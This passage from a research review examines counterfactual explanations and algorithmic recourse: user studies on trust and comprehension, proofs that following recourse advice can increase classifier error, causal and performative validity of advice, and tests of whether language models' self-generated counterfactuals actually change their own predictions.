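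Research on other kinds of explanation is just as divided. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021), 300 people each made 50 decisions about either incomes or reoffending, with feedback after every decision. One group had no AI, one saw predictions, and one saw predictions with if-then rules that explained them. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but the rules did not significantly help them do so. The income predictions were right 84 per cent of the time, and people who saw them decided better than people without AI, whether or not they also saw the rules. The reoffending predictions were right 69 per cent of the time, and neither group that saw them did significantly better than people without AI.

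The user study in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that participants were fairly confident in correct outputs regardless of the amount of explanation. When the model was wrong, their confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation, as did their willingness to accept its mistakes.

Small samples also make the findings harder to interpret. An experiment with 15 people per group can detect only large effects, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no effect. When small experiments do find a significant effect, they tend to overestimate it.

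### The missing experiment

A direct test of the critics' argument would give some participants a good model and others a poor one. Within each group, some would see counterfactuals from a search with a plausibility filter, some would see unfiltered ones, and some would see none. If the critics are right, participants who see unfiltered counterfactuals will rely less on the poor model than on the good one, and the filter will shrink this difference.

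No published experiment appears to have done this, although two older ones come close. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) combined three levels of model accuracy with three levels of explanation fidelity. Accuracy affected trust the most. For a model of medium accuracy, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust, but high-fidelity ones did not. Self-reported trust again differed from people's behaviour. However, the experiment varied fidelity rather than plausibility, which is the critics' concern.

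*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested good and faulty visual explanations with both accurate and inaccurate models, and measured trust by how close people's own guesses came to the model's predictions. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust, even when the predictions were inaccurate. People may pay little attention to the quality of explanations, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect, since some of the estimated effects were as large as 30 to 40 per cent of the average.

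Röber and colleagues call for research that varies model accuracy and explanation quality together. One such experiment could use the lending models F and G. Participants would play loan officers and read explanations of refusals by one of the two models, with or without the filter that hides F's use of phone numbers. They would all then see an application from someone with an income of 20 and three phone numbers, which F approves and G rejects. The experiment would test whether participants who had read only filtered explanations were more likely to accept F's approval.

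## Experiments on what people come to believe from counterfactuals

Whether people follow a prediction depends partly on what they believe about the model, and a counterfactual can change those beliefs. A rejected applicant may like the explanation because the advice suits her, learn from it how the model decides, or conclude from it that the model is good. She can have one of these reactions without the others. For example, she may like the explanation without understanding the model, and even if she does understand it, she may not know how often it is right.

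### What people like

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer the counterfactuals that do best on the usual requirements. In a pilot study, 20 people imagined that a lender had rejected them and, for each of 20 applications, chose between two ways to reverse the decision. Their choice matched the option favoured by proximity in 63.81 per cent of cases and the option favoured by sparsity in about 69 per cent, compared with about half for random choice.

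However, the pairs were not typical. The researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change, and used only pairs in which weighted and unweighted distance favoured different options. Proximity may match people's preferences more often when the two measures agree.

The researchers' own weights predicted choices worse than no weights at all. One participant, for example, would rather have moved to a government job than asked for a smaller loan. In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues therefore estimated separate weights for each of 41 people, using their choices between 25 pairs of counterfactuals:

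> weighted distance = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Here wᵢ is how hard the person finds it to change feature i. In a later interview, people chose a counterfactual with a lower weighted distance over one with a lower unweighted distance 80.2 per cent of the time. Many also had firm limits on the changes they would accept. One person would not accept advice to raise a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments.

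Proximity therefore doesn't capture whether a change is easy for the particular person, which is much of what people value in advice. But better advice isn't evidence of a better model. With the bank's flawed model F, weighting changes by how easy they are for each person would probably rank listing a second phone number first.

### Automated scores and human ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared seven automated scores with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals came from models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, whether someone has heart disease and which of seven weight categories a person belongs to. Each participant saw 12 of them, as tables with the changed features highlighted, and answered five questions about each on a four-point scale: whether the predicted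 class was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into an overall rating.

Only one score, the trust score, correlated significantly with the overall rating (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). Despite its name, it has nothing to do with anyone's trust:

> trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

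Both distances are measured from the counterfactual to its nearest training records, so a high score means the counterfactual lies well within its class. A correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. The other six scores, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data, all had correlations smaller than 0.1.

The results also differed between data sets. For mushrooms, ratings correlated negatively with the number of changed features and the size of the change (−0.38 to −0.64 across the significant scores). For weight categories, the significant correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there were none. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. Combining the scores to predict ratings did not help much, and even the best type of model did worse on average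 than guessing the mean rating every time.

The direction of these correlations is unclear. On the answer scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. They read the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which assumes that high numbers are good. But their average for understandability is 1.87, the lowest of the five. On the original scale, this means that people mostly understood the explanations, and on a reversed scale, that they mostly did not. The averages therefore probably use the original scale. If the correlations do too, people preferred larger changes to mushrooms and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with high trust scores. Under either reading, no score consistently predicted what people liked.

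### Learning more without noticing it

Plausibility might still help people understand a model, whether or not they like the explanations more. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested this with a game about feeding aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a good mixture made their pack of aliens grow. Under a hidden rule, growth increased with the number of leaves from plant 2, but only if the mixture also contained one or two leaves from plant 4 or at least four from plant 5.

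After every second round, players saw which mixtures would have worked better. One group got the closest counterfactuals, and the other got plausible ones, which in this study meant mixtures that occurred in the model's training data. The researchers expected the plausible ones to help more.

They recruited 100 people and analysed the data of 74, after excluding those who had rushed or answered carelessly. By the end, players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs. The difference was large in round 12 (d = 1.10, in standard deviations) and smaller in round 11 (d = 0.69), where it would not be significant after correcting for testing twelve rounds. Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly.

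Despite this difference in success, both groups rated the feedback about equally helpful, with averages of 3.70 for the closest counterfactuals and 3.64 for the plausible ones. The more successful players, who saw the closest counterfactuals, were also no better at explaining the rule. When asked which of the five plants mattered, they classified an average of 2.85 correctly, compared with 3.21 in the other group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant, but only the group with plausible counterfactuals did significantly better than guessing. "Understanding" therefore covers two separate abilities here, choosing well and being able to say why.

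Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find small changes easier to take in and more plausible because they resemble what the player has just done. Nobody knows what aliens normally eat, so restricting counterfactuals to realistic diets could not draw on the players' knowledge. Plausibility may help more with loans, where people have some idea of what real applicants look like. The experiment also tested only one way of making counterfactuals plausible.

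People's sense of understanding was misleading in another study, *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues had 64 students explore counterfactuals for a model whose features were labelled only with letters. One group could control which features the search was likely to change, a second got random settings and a third got fixed ones. The groups did equally well, within the margin of error, on questions about which features mattered and what the model would predict. Yet the students with fixed settings felt they understood the algorithm best.

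Liking and understanding can also improve together. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) analysed 70 players of a similar alien game, who got counterfactuals from a method that uses their feedback, counterfactuals from DiCE, or none. The feedback-based method improved performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust. All four rose together, so the result does not show whether people trusted the system more because they understood it or because they enjoyed using it.

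### What readers wrongly infer

People may also infer things that an explanation does not contain. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four types of explanation for predictions of disease risk. In one counterfactual, the model would have predicted a low risk if the patient's glucose had been 150 and their body mass index 30.

For each type of explanation, participants judged one statement that they could settle from the explanation and one that they couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For counterfactuals, the second statement was about whether the features mentioned were the most important ones for the prediction. The right answer was "cannot infer", because a counterfactual doesn't show which features are most important.

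| Type of explanation | Right about what it stated | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of predictions as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model's own formula or decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from Xuan and colleagues' regression results. Random guessing would give the right answer a third of the time.

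Six in ten people therefore drew a conclusion that the counterfactual did not support. An applicant who makes the same mistake with "income 40" will think that income matters most in the bank's model, and will have even less reason to ask about phone numbers. Inaccurate explanations did not cause the mistake, because Xuan and colleagues used models simple enough to check that every explanation was true.

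Counterfactuals misled fewer people than the other explanation types did, but possibly only because they were confusing. Participants found them harder to understand than the map and the chart, and less detailed than any other type. Confused people may choose "cannot infer" because they are unsure. However, participants with low confidence chose that answer only slightly more often than average. Some of the differences may also come from the statements, which differed between types.

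Participants who understood what an explanation stated were not significantly less likely to read too much into it. Across all types of explanation, those who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits, although this difference was not significant for counterfactuals.

### From the model to the world

Readers may also assume that a change that alters the model's output would have the same effect in reality. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in two experiments with 364 people in total, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*.

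In the first, 93 people advised a friend called Tom who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, can plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as an office plant, seem irrelevant, and a few, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause it. The participants formed three groups:

- The first heard nothing about AI.
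- The second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The third also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then rated each factor from 0 to 100 on how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and on how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his salary.

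People who read counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups (p < 0.001), but their expectations did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.36). On the whole, the counterfactuals strengthened people's belief that the factors could be used to get a high salary, but not their belief that the factors indicate one. The effect was small, with the groups accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in recommendations (η² = 0.03). There was no significant effect for education and job sector, which people already thought could raise a salary.

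The second experiment, with 271 people, tested a correction. It repeated the three groups, but half of the participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor linked to higher salaries does not necessarily cause them. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note added that the explanations were about these correlations too. Those who read the note saw it again before they answered the questions.

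Without the note, counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone (p = 0.02). The note weakened the recommendations of people who saw counterfactuals (p = 0.01), to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn give no effect size for this experiment, but applying the usual formula to their test statistic gives an η² of about 0.03 across all six groups.

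People who had read the note and seen counterfactuals still recommended the changes more strongly than people who had heard nothing about AI (p = 0.002). In this experiment, unlike the first, the prediction alone was enough to strengthen recommendations. The note therefore removed the extra effect of the counterfactuals but not the effect of the prediction.

The statistics call for some caution. In the first experiment, the reported η² fits the test statistic only if all 837 answers count as independent:

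> η² = (27 − 2) / (837 − 3) ≈ 0.03

But the answers came from 93 people who gave nine each, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Ignoring this can make results look more certain than they are. That matters most for the second experiment, where the main p-values were 0.01 and 0.02.

Neither experiment asked people how good the AI system was. A system that would change its prediction because of an office plant deserves suspicion, and this flaw was explicit in the counterfactual. In the first experiment, people who saw counterfactuals were less confident in their expectations than those who had heard nothing about AI. Tešić and Hahn speculated that the odd factors had made them doubt the system, but the second experiment did not support this. The counterfactuals still influenced people's advice to Tom, whatever they thought of the system.

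### From a good explanation to an accurate prediction

Liedeker and colleagues asked people whether the predicted class was accurate, which is a question about the quality of individual predictions. They treated the answers as one of five ratings of how good people found the explanation. The five ratings rose and fell together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions gives similar answers, was 0.88 out of a possible 1, and a single underlying component explained 74.1 per cent of the variation.

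Liedeker and colleagues used this result to justify averaging the ratings, but it may also show how people judge the model. If people rate a prediction as more accurate when they like its explanation, they may be using the explanation as evidence that the model is right, even though whether a mushroom is poisonous does not depend on how well someone explains the prediction.

An alpha of 0.88 does not by itself establish that the accuracy ratings moved with the others, because four closely related questions could produce nearly the same figure alone. Liedeker and colleagues do not report separate correlations between the five questions. But the spread of the ratings helps to fill this gap, at least for the data on weight categories. The standard deviation was 0.30 for accuracy and 0.27, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.33 for the other four. If accuracy had been unrelated to the rest, the overall rating could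 have varied by no more than

> √(0.30² + (0.27 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.33)²) / 5 ≈ 0.24

even if the other four had agreed perfectly. It actually varied by 0.27, so people did tend to give higher accuracy ratings where they also thought better of the explanation.

This pattern would appear if sensible explanations gave people a false sense of quality, but it could also have other causes. People may find an explanation convincing because they already agree with the prediction, as someone might who knows that a mushroom with a fishy smell is probably poisonous. Participants also answered all five questions about the same table on the same scale, so a general good or bad impression could have affected every answer. Some cases may also be clearer than others, with predictions that are easier to verify and explanations that are easier to follow. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have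 to show different people the same prediction with explanations of different quality, which Liedeker and colleagues did not do.

The study also used only good models. Their F1 scores on test data were 1.00 for mushrooms, 0.95 for weight categories and 0.85 for heart disease. The F1 score combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. People who believed the predictions were therefore usually right to do so, and the study cannot show whether they would have believed a bad model just as readily.

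## Proofs and simulations of what happens when people follow the advice

Tešić and Hahn's participants treated counterfactuals about a salary prediction as advice on how to earn more. Such advice can fail even if it describes the model correctly, because following it may change the model's decision without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls a change in the model's decision *acceptance* and a change in the actual outcome *improvement*.

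In their example, a hospital lets visitors without a recent test enter only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. The model's inputs include symptoms, so a visitor who takes cough drops may get in while being just as infectious as before. The advice to take cough drops would meet the usual requirements, because it is valid, asks for a small change and is easy to follow, and a visitor without a cough is realistic.

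Nobody can observe the same applicant both with and without the advice, so researchers rely on proofs and on simulated people whose outcomes they control.

### What each method optimises

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) sets out three methods. Below, x is the person's record, ŷ is the model's decision and y is the actual outcome. For both ŷ and y, 1 is the favourable value. An action the person takes, such as getting a degree, is written a, and t is the method's target chance of success.

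> counterfactual explanation: the cheapest x′ with ŷ(x′) = 1
>
> causal recourse: the cheapest a with P(ŷ = 1 after a | x) ≥ t
>
> improvement-focused recourse: the cheapest a with P(y = 1 after a | x) ≥ t

Causal recourse accounts for side effects, such as a raise that also increases someone's savings, but it is still designed only to change the model's decision, whereas improvement-focused recourse is designed to change the actual outcome. It never recommends changing a mere symptom of the outcome, because only changes to the outcome's causes can affect it.

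König and colleagues (2022) tested the methods on four simulated data sets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In three of them, people could change features that were effects of the outcome with little effort, and counterfactual explanations and causal recourse almost never led to improvement. In a simulation of hiring programmers, for example, both methods advised applicants only to polish their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Improvement-focused recourse advised them to get a degree or gain experience, which took more effort but made them qualified.

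On the fourth data set, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could game the model. Even so, causal recourse led to improvement in only about half of cases. It recommends the easiest action that gets the applicant past the model's threshold of 0.5, and if the model is accurate, a score of 0.5 means a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome.

Improvement-focused recourse does not aim at acceptance directly, but acceptance follows if the model recognises improvement. Suppose that an action gives people a probability γ of a good outcome, that the model's average score after the action equals γ, and that the model approves scores above t. König and colleagues prove that

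> P(approval) ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.5, advice that gives a 95 per cent chance of improvement gives at least a 90 per cent chance of approval. If the chance of improvement is 75 per cent, the guaranteed minimum chance of approval is only 50 per cent.

### Why following the advice can increase errors

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, asked how recourse affects a model's expected error, which they call risk. Without recourse, this is the probability that the model misjudges a person's original record. With recourse, it is the probability that the model misjudges the record the person has after receiving advice and perhaps following it. They consider two extremes:

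- In the *compliant* case, people who change their record become as likely to repay as those who had such a record all along.
- In the *defiant* case, their chance of repaying stays the same.

They then consider the most accurate classifier possible, which approves applicants who are at least as likely to repay as to default. The nearest counterfactual lies on its decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is normally exactly 50 per cent. If a rejected applicant has a 10 per cent chance of repaying, her rejection has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If she then moves to the boundary and the model approves her, the approval has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong in the compliant case and a 90 per cent chance in the defiant case.

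Let m be the share of all applicants who are rejected and follow the advice, and q the share of these who would have repaid anyway. The theorem by Fokkema and colleagues then amounts to

> compliant: increase in error = m × (½ − q)
>
> defiant: increase in error = m × (1 − 2q)

Both increases are positive because the classifier rejects people who are more likely to default than to repay, so q is below ½. The result holds whatever share of rejected applicants follow the advice, and for any measure of effort that rises steadily with the size of the change.

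In their numerical example, creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants are equally common and each group follows a bell curve. If every rejected applicant follows the advice, the error rises from about 12 per cent to 31 per cent in the compliant case and 50 per cent in the defiant one. For 1,000 applicants, this works out as follows:

| | Loans repaid | Loans defaulted on | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted | Errors |
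|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 438 | 62 | 62 | 438 | 124 |
| Recourse, compliant | 688 | 312 | 0 | 0 | 312 |
| Recourse, defiant | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful when it increases the error, but recourse in the compliant row may not be harmful overall. That row contains 250 more repaid loans as well as 250 more defaults, so a bank that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default would make the same profit as before. Whether the applicants are better off depends on how bad a default is for them. The harm is clear in the defiant row, where the bank would lose its entire profit.

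Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible does not reliably solve the problem. Some methods select counterfactuals past the boundary, in regions with more data, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that this selection is based on how common a record is, not on how likely such people are to repay. In the defiant case, people's chances of repaying don't change, so it makes no difference where the advice leads.

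### Exceptions in which errors fall

Fokkema and colleagues tested ten classifiers on three artificial data sets, assuming the compliant case. On two of the data sets, recourse increased the error of every classifier. The largest neural network's error, for example, rose from 3 to 26 per cent on the half-moons data. The clearest exception was logistic regression on the third data set, where one class forms a ring around the other. Its boundary can only be straight, which suits this pattern badly, and recourse reduced its error from 52 to 36 per cent.

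They also used three counterfactual methods on three real data sets. Real data do not record what would have happened after a change, so the researchers drew the new outcomes from a separate model trained to estimate probabilities. On census data, the average error rose in 28 of 30 combinations of classifier and method. It fell for two tree-based classifiers with Wachter and colleagues' method, in one case from 15 to 5 per cent. On Give Me Some Credit, recourse seemed to reduce errors, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this. Several classifiers on that data set did worse than approving everybody.

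The formula for the compliant case shows why recourse can reduce a poor classifier's errors. If the classifier rejects many people who would have repaid, q can exceed ½, and approving those people after a change corrects more mistakes than it creates. By the theorem, errors rise after recourse even for the best possible model, so a rise does not show that the original model was bad.

A lender can also prepare for recourse by raising its cut-off. Suppose that an income of 40 is the most accurate cut-off and that rejected applicants will raise their income by up to 5 to get a loan. If the lender sets the cut-off at 45, people with incomes between 40 and 45 will raise them to 45 and those below 40 will not reach it, so the same people get loans as without recourse. In the defiant case, the number of errors stays the same and the only effect is extra work for some applicants. In the compliant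 case, the applicants who raise their income become more likely to repay, so errors fall. This is the only setting in which Fokkema and colleagues find a theoretical advantage to recourse for an accurate model.

### When the lender retrains the model

Upadhyay and colleagues' robust recourse protects applicants against model updates within a set range. König and colleagues (2025) examine updates that the advice itself causes. If many people follow the advice, they change the data on which the lender trains the next model. The advice is *performatively valid* if the best retrained model still approves every record that the old model approved, whatever the mix of old and new data.

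They prove that advice has this property if knowing whether someone acted on it would not help predict the outcome once the person's new record is known. If there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail to have this property in only two ways, and both involve effects of the outcome.

The advice may tell people to change an effect of the quality the model is meant to predict. Programmers with a lot of GitHub activity tend to be skilled, but some tools generate daily activity automatically. If many rejected applicants use them, activity stops indicating skill, and a retrained model may ignore it. Applicants who followed the advice then get rejected again.

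The other problem can occur even if the advice is to change only causes, because the original decision may have depended on an effect. In an example by König and colleagues, a company invites applicants who are more likely than not to be qualified. Qualification depends on having a degree and on autonomy, an unrecorded trait distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified are.

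| Degree | GitHub activity | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0% | reject |
| no | yes | 100% | invite |
| yes | yes | 55% | invite |

The company rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, whose autonomy must be 0.55 or lower. Suppose that they follow advice to get a degree. They then become active on GitHub too, and their records look the same as those of the original graduates. But only those with autonomy above 0.45 are qualified, which is 0.10 / 0.55, or 18 per cent. If they make up 20 per cent of the graduates in the new training data, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to

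> 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.55 ≈ 0.48

If people who followed the advice make up 20 per cent of all the data, they are a third of the graduates, and the share of graduates who are qualified falls to 43 per cent. This is below one half, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including the kind of graduate the original model invited.

Whether improvement-focused recourse would give this advice depends on the version. One version uses only the causal graph, which shows which features affect which others, and averages over similar people. It would estimate the chance of being qualified after a degree at 55 per cent and recommend one. The individualised version also uses the equations behind the graph. It would infer low autonomy from the applicant's missing GitHub activity and estimate the chance at 18 per cent, too low to recommend a degree if the target is 50 per cent.

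König and colleagues also find that advice to change only causes stays valid if the unrecorded influences take new random values before the next application, as a person's mood might. It also stays valid in many simple cases where these influences don't change and are either added to the effects of the recorded features or multiplied by them.

They then simulated college admissions with a model that predicts first-year grades. They took the causal graph from earlier research and fitted its equations to real student data. After some of the rejected applicants had followed the advice, they retrained the model on data that included these applicants as a third of the sample. The acceptance rate of people who had followed the advice dropped by nearly 80 per cent when the advice came from counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but did not change when it came from improvement-focused recourse.

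The size of the drop is partly due to the simulation's design. The simulation had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change so that the differences between methods would be clear. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse therefore always recommended changing the effect. The simulation shows how badly their advice can fail when a model is easy to game, but not how often models are easy to game in real admissions.

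Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, try to design the model and the advice together. They simulate people's responses to a model, retrain it on the resulting data and repeat until it stops changing. They prove that the model will settle in this way if people respond weakly enough. The proof is very conservative, covering only response strengths up to about 10⁻⁸ on their scale when its constants are estimated from their data. In simulations on Taiwanese credit data, full retraining settled at every strength they tried, but on artificial loan data it failed to settle at strengths of 5 and above. The stronger the response, the more the resulting models outperformed one trained as if nobody would respond.

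With their linear score and quadratic costs, the method recommends the same change to everyone, whatever their record, which is less individual advice than the word "recourse" suggests. For the Taiwanese data, the "true" scores came from a logistic regression, so the results do not show what would happen to actual defaults.

### Competition for places

When places are limited, advice can fail even if the model is not retrained. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four applicants for two places, where the resulting cut-off is a score of 0.51. The two rejected applicants follow advice that raises their scores to about 0.51. When they reapply, they compete with two newcomers, one of whom has a higher score, so one of the reapplicants is rejected again.

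In their simulations, advice that aimed for the most recent cut-off worked for only about 40 per cent of the people who fully followed it. Their own method learns by trial and error to set a higher target, which makes the advice more reliable, but fewer people manage to follow it. This trade-off gets worse when the advice must stay valid for five application rounds instead of one. The simulations contain no causal links between features and measure only acceptance, so they provide no evidence about improvement.

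### Working without a complete causal model

Most of the promising results for improvement-focused recourse assume a known causal graph with no hidden common causes and, for the individualised version, known equations as well. König and colleagues admit that such knowledge is rarely available, but write that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible". Work from 2026 shows how much weaker the advice becomes when part of this knowledge is missing.

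Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, assume a known graph but unknown equations. They prove that even unlimited data may not settle what an action would do for a particular person. In their example, an action X raises a score W by 1 on average, and a person needs a score of 1 to succeed. The unrecorded influence U follows a bell curve centred on zero. Two possible worlds differ only in what happens to U when someone takes the action:

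> world A: W = X + U
>
> world B: W = X + U without the action, W = X − U with it

Since the bell curve is symmetric, both worlds produce the same data, even in an experiment that assigns the action at random. But the action would raise a person's score from 0.5 to 1.5 in world A and leave it at 0.5 in world B, so she cannot learn from such data whether the action would raise her score.

Plečko and colleagues also criticise earlier causal methods for assuming that nothing else about the person changes between attempts. In their numerical example, a student scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1, and attending office hours adds 1 point. She would be certain to pass the resit if everything else stayed the same, but her sleep and stress levels will differ, which reduces her chance of passing to 50 per cent.

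One proposal is to collect records of the same people before and after they follow advice. These records show how strongly a person's unrecorded circumstances carry over from one attempt to the next, and can reveal that the assumptions behind the advice are wrong. In a test on partly simulated credit data, records of 500 people who had followed advice, together with 5,000 ordinary records, were usually enough to detect a violation of those assumptions. The drawback is that some people must follow the advice before anyone knows how well it works.

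*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a single known causal graph. Several graphs can fit the same data equally well but imply different effects for the same action. In the paper's example, the data can't show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest advice to follow under either graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs.

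They therefore search for a single action that works under every candidate graph, or under a chosen share of them. In simulations with 20 features and 1,000 rejected people, they got the following results:

| Advice must work under | People offered advice | Advice that really flipped the decision |
|---|---|---|
| all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| at least 80% of the graphs | 436 | 184 |

Relaxing the requirement gave more people advice but helped fewer of them, because the true graph was sometimes one of those on which the advice was allowed to fail. All 436 recommendations in the second row passed a fresh check against the required share of graphs, but only 42 per cent worked in the simulated world. The strict requirement, however, can leave most people without advice. In a loan simulation in which applicants could not change their savings directly, Li and colleagues found advice that satisfied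 four candidate graphs for only 200 of 1,000 people, and eight graphs for only 19.

Their method makes causal recourse less dependent on one graph, but it still needs a correct set of candidate graphs and no hidden common causes. It also counts advice as successful when the model's decision changes, whether or not the person would repay, so it is not improvement-focused recourse.

### What the applicant is promised

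Even a valid and actionable counterfactual concerns only the decision of today's model. Telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income therefore does not support the conclusion that she will get it once her income rises, or that she will then be able to repay it. She may still take the explanation as a promise of the first, and perhaps also of the second. Her trust can be misplaced even if the model is as accurate as possible, because the model's predictions are least certain at its decision boundary.

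A lender could guarantee that it will honour its advice. But if the advice does not lead to improvement, König and colleagues call such a guarantee "a binding commitment to misclassification". Without a guarantee, the applicant risks wasting her effort. König and colleagues suggest telling people the probability of acceptance and the group to which it applies, for example that among people with the same postcode, vaccination leads to acceptance with at least a certain probability. Li and colleagues would also have the lender state under which candidate graphs the advice fails. Such statements are less misleading than a bare counterfactual, but the probabilities may be wrong if the causal assumptions behind them are wrong.

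Advice that helps people can also hide a model's flaws. Improvement-focused recourse leaves out features that do not cause the outcome, so it would never mention phone numbers under the flawed lending model F. König and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of someone refused entry to an event because the model links their country of origin to Covid. Advice to get vaccinated could lower that person's actual risk, but it would not reveal the reason for the refusal. They recommend also showing people counterfactuals that could help them contest the decision, including one that changes the country of origin.

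## Language models that explain themselves

A counterfactual search runs altered records through the model until one of them changes the output. People who use a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, can instead ask it what would have changed its answer. The reply usually sounds sensible, because language models learn to write from vast amounts of human text. But nobody has checked whether the suggested change would change the answer, so the explanation may be invalid. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that as models become more capable, their reasoning may become more plausible without becoming more faithful.

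### Testing a model's own counterfactuals

In a self-generated counterfactual explanation, a model describes a change to the input that would supposedly have changed its prediction. For example, it might write that it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. To test this, a researcher gives the changed input to the same model and checks whether the prediction changes. The researcher does this in a new conversation because the original prediction could influence the second one.

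Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could ask for a prediction on every possible record and find the smallest change that would have reversed each prediction.

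When asked for a counterfactual without further instructions, the models usually gave valid ones that changed far too much. On the income task, 97 per cent were valid on average, and those from o3 were valid on all three tasks. But when o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases. Almost any model would classify that house as expensive, so the explanation reveals very little about o3.

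When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. Validity on the income task fell to 36 per cent. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in 14.9 per cent of cases, up from 2.9 per cent without the instruction.

Unstable predictions do not explain these failures. For one model, 91.4 per cent of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. Difficulty measuring distance is not enough to explain them either, since o3 correctly picked the nearest of four records in all 1,000 trials. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own decision. Instructing the model to make this prediction raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

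### Larger models and longer texts

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, gave ten models two language tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their own answer. The table shows how often this worked, averaged over three prompts:

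| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 20% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues call this rate faithfulness, but it measures validity. A model can also succeed with film reviews while having little knowledge of its own decisions, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change nearly any competent classifier's prediction. The edited texts stayed close to the originals, but nobody can search all possible texts to check whether a smaller edit would have worked.

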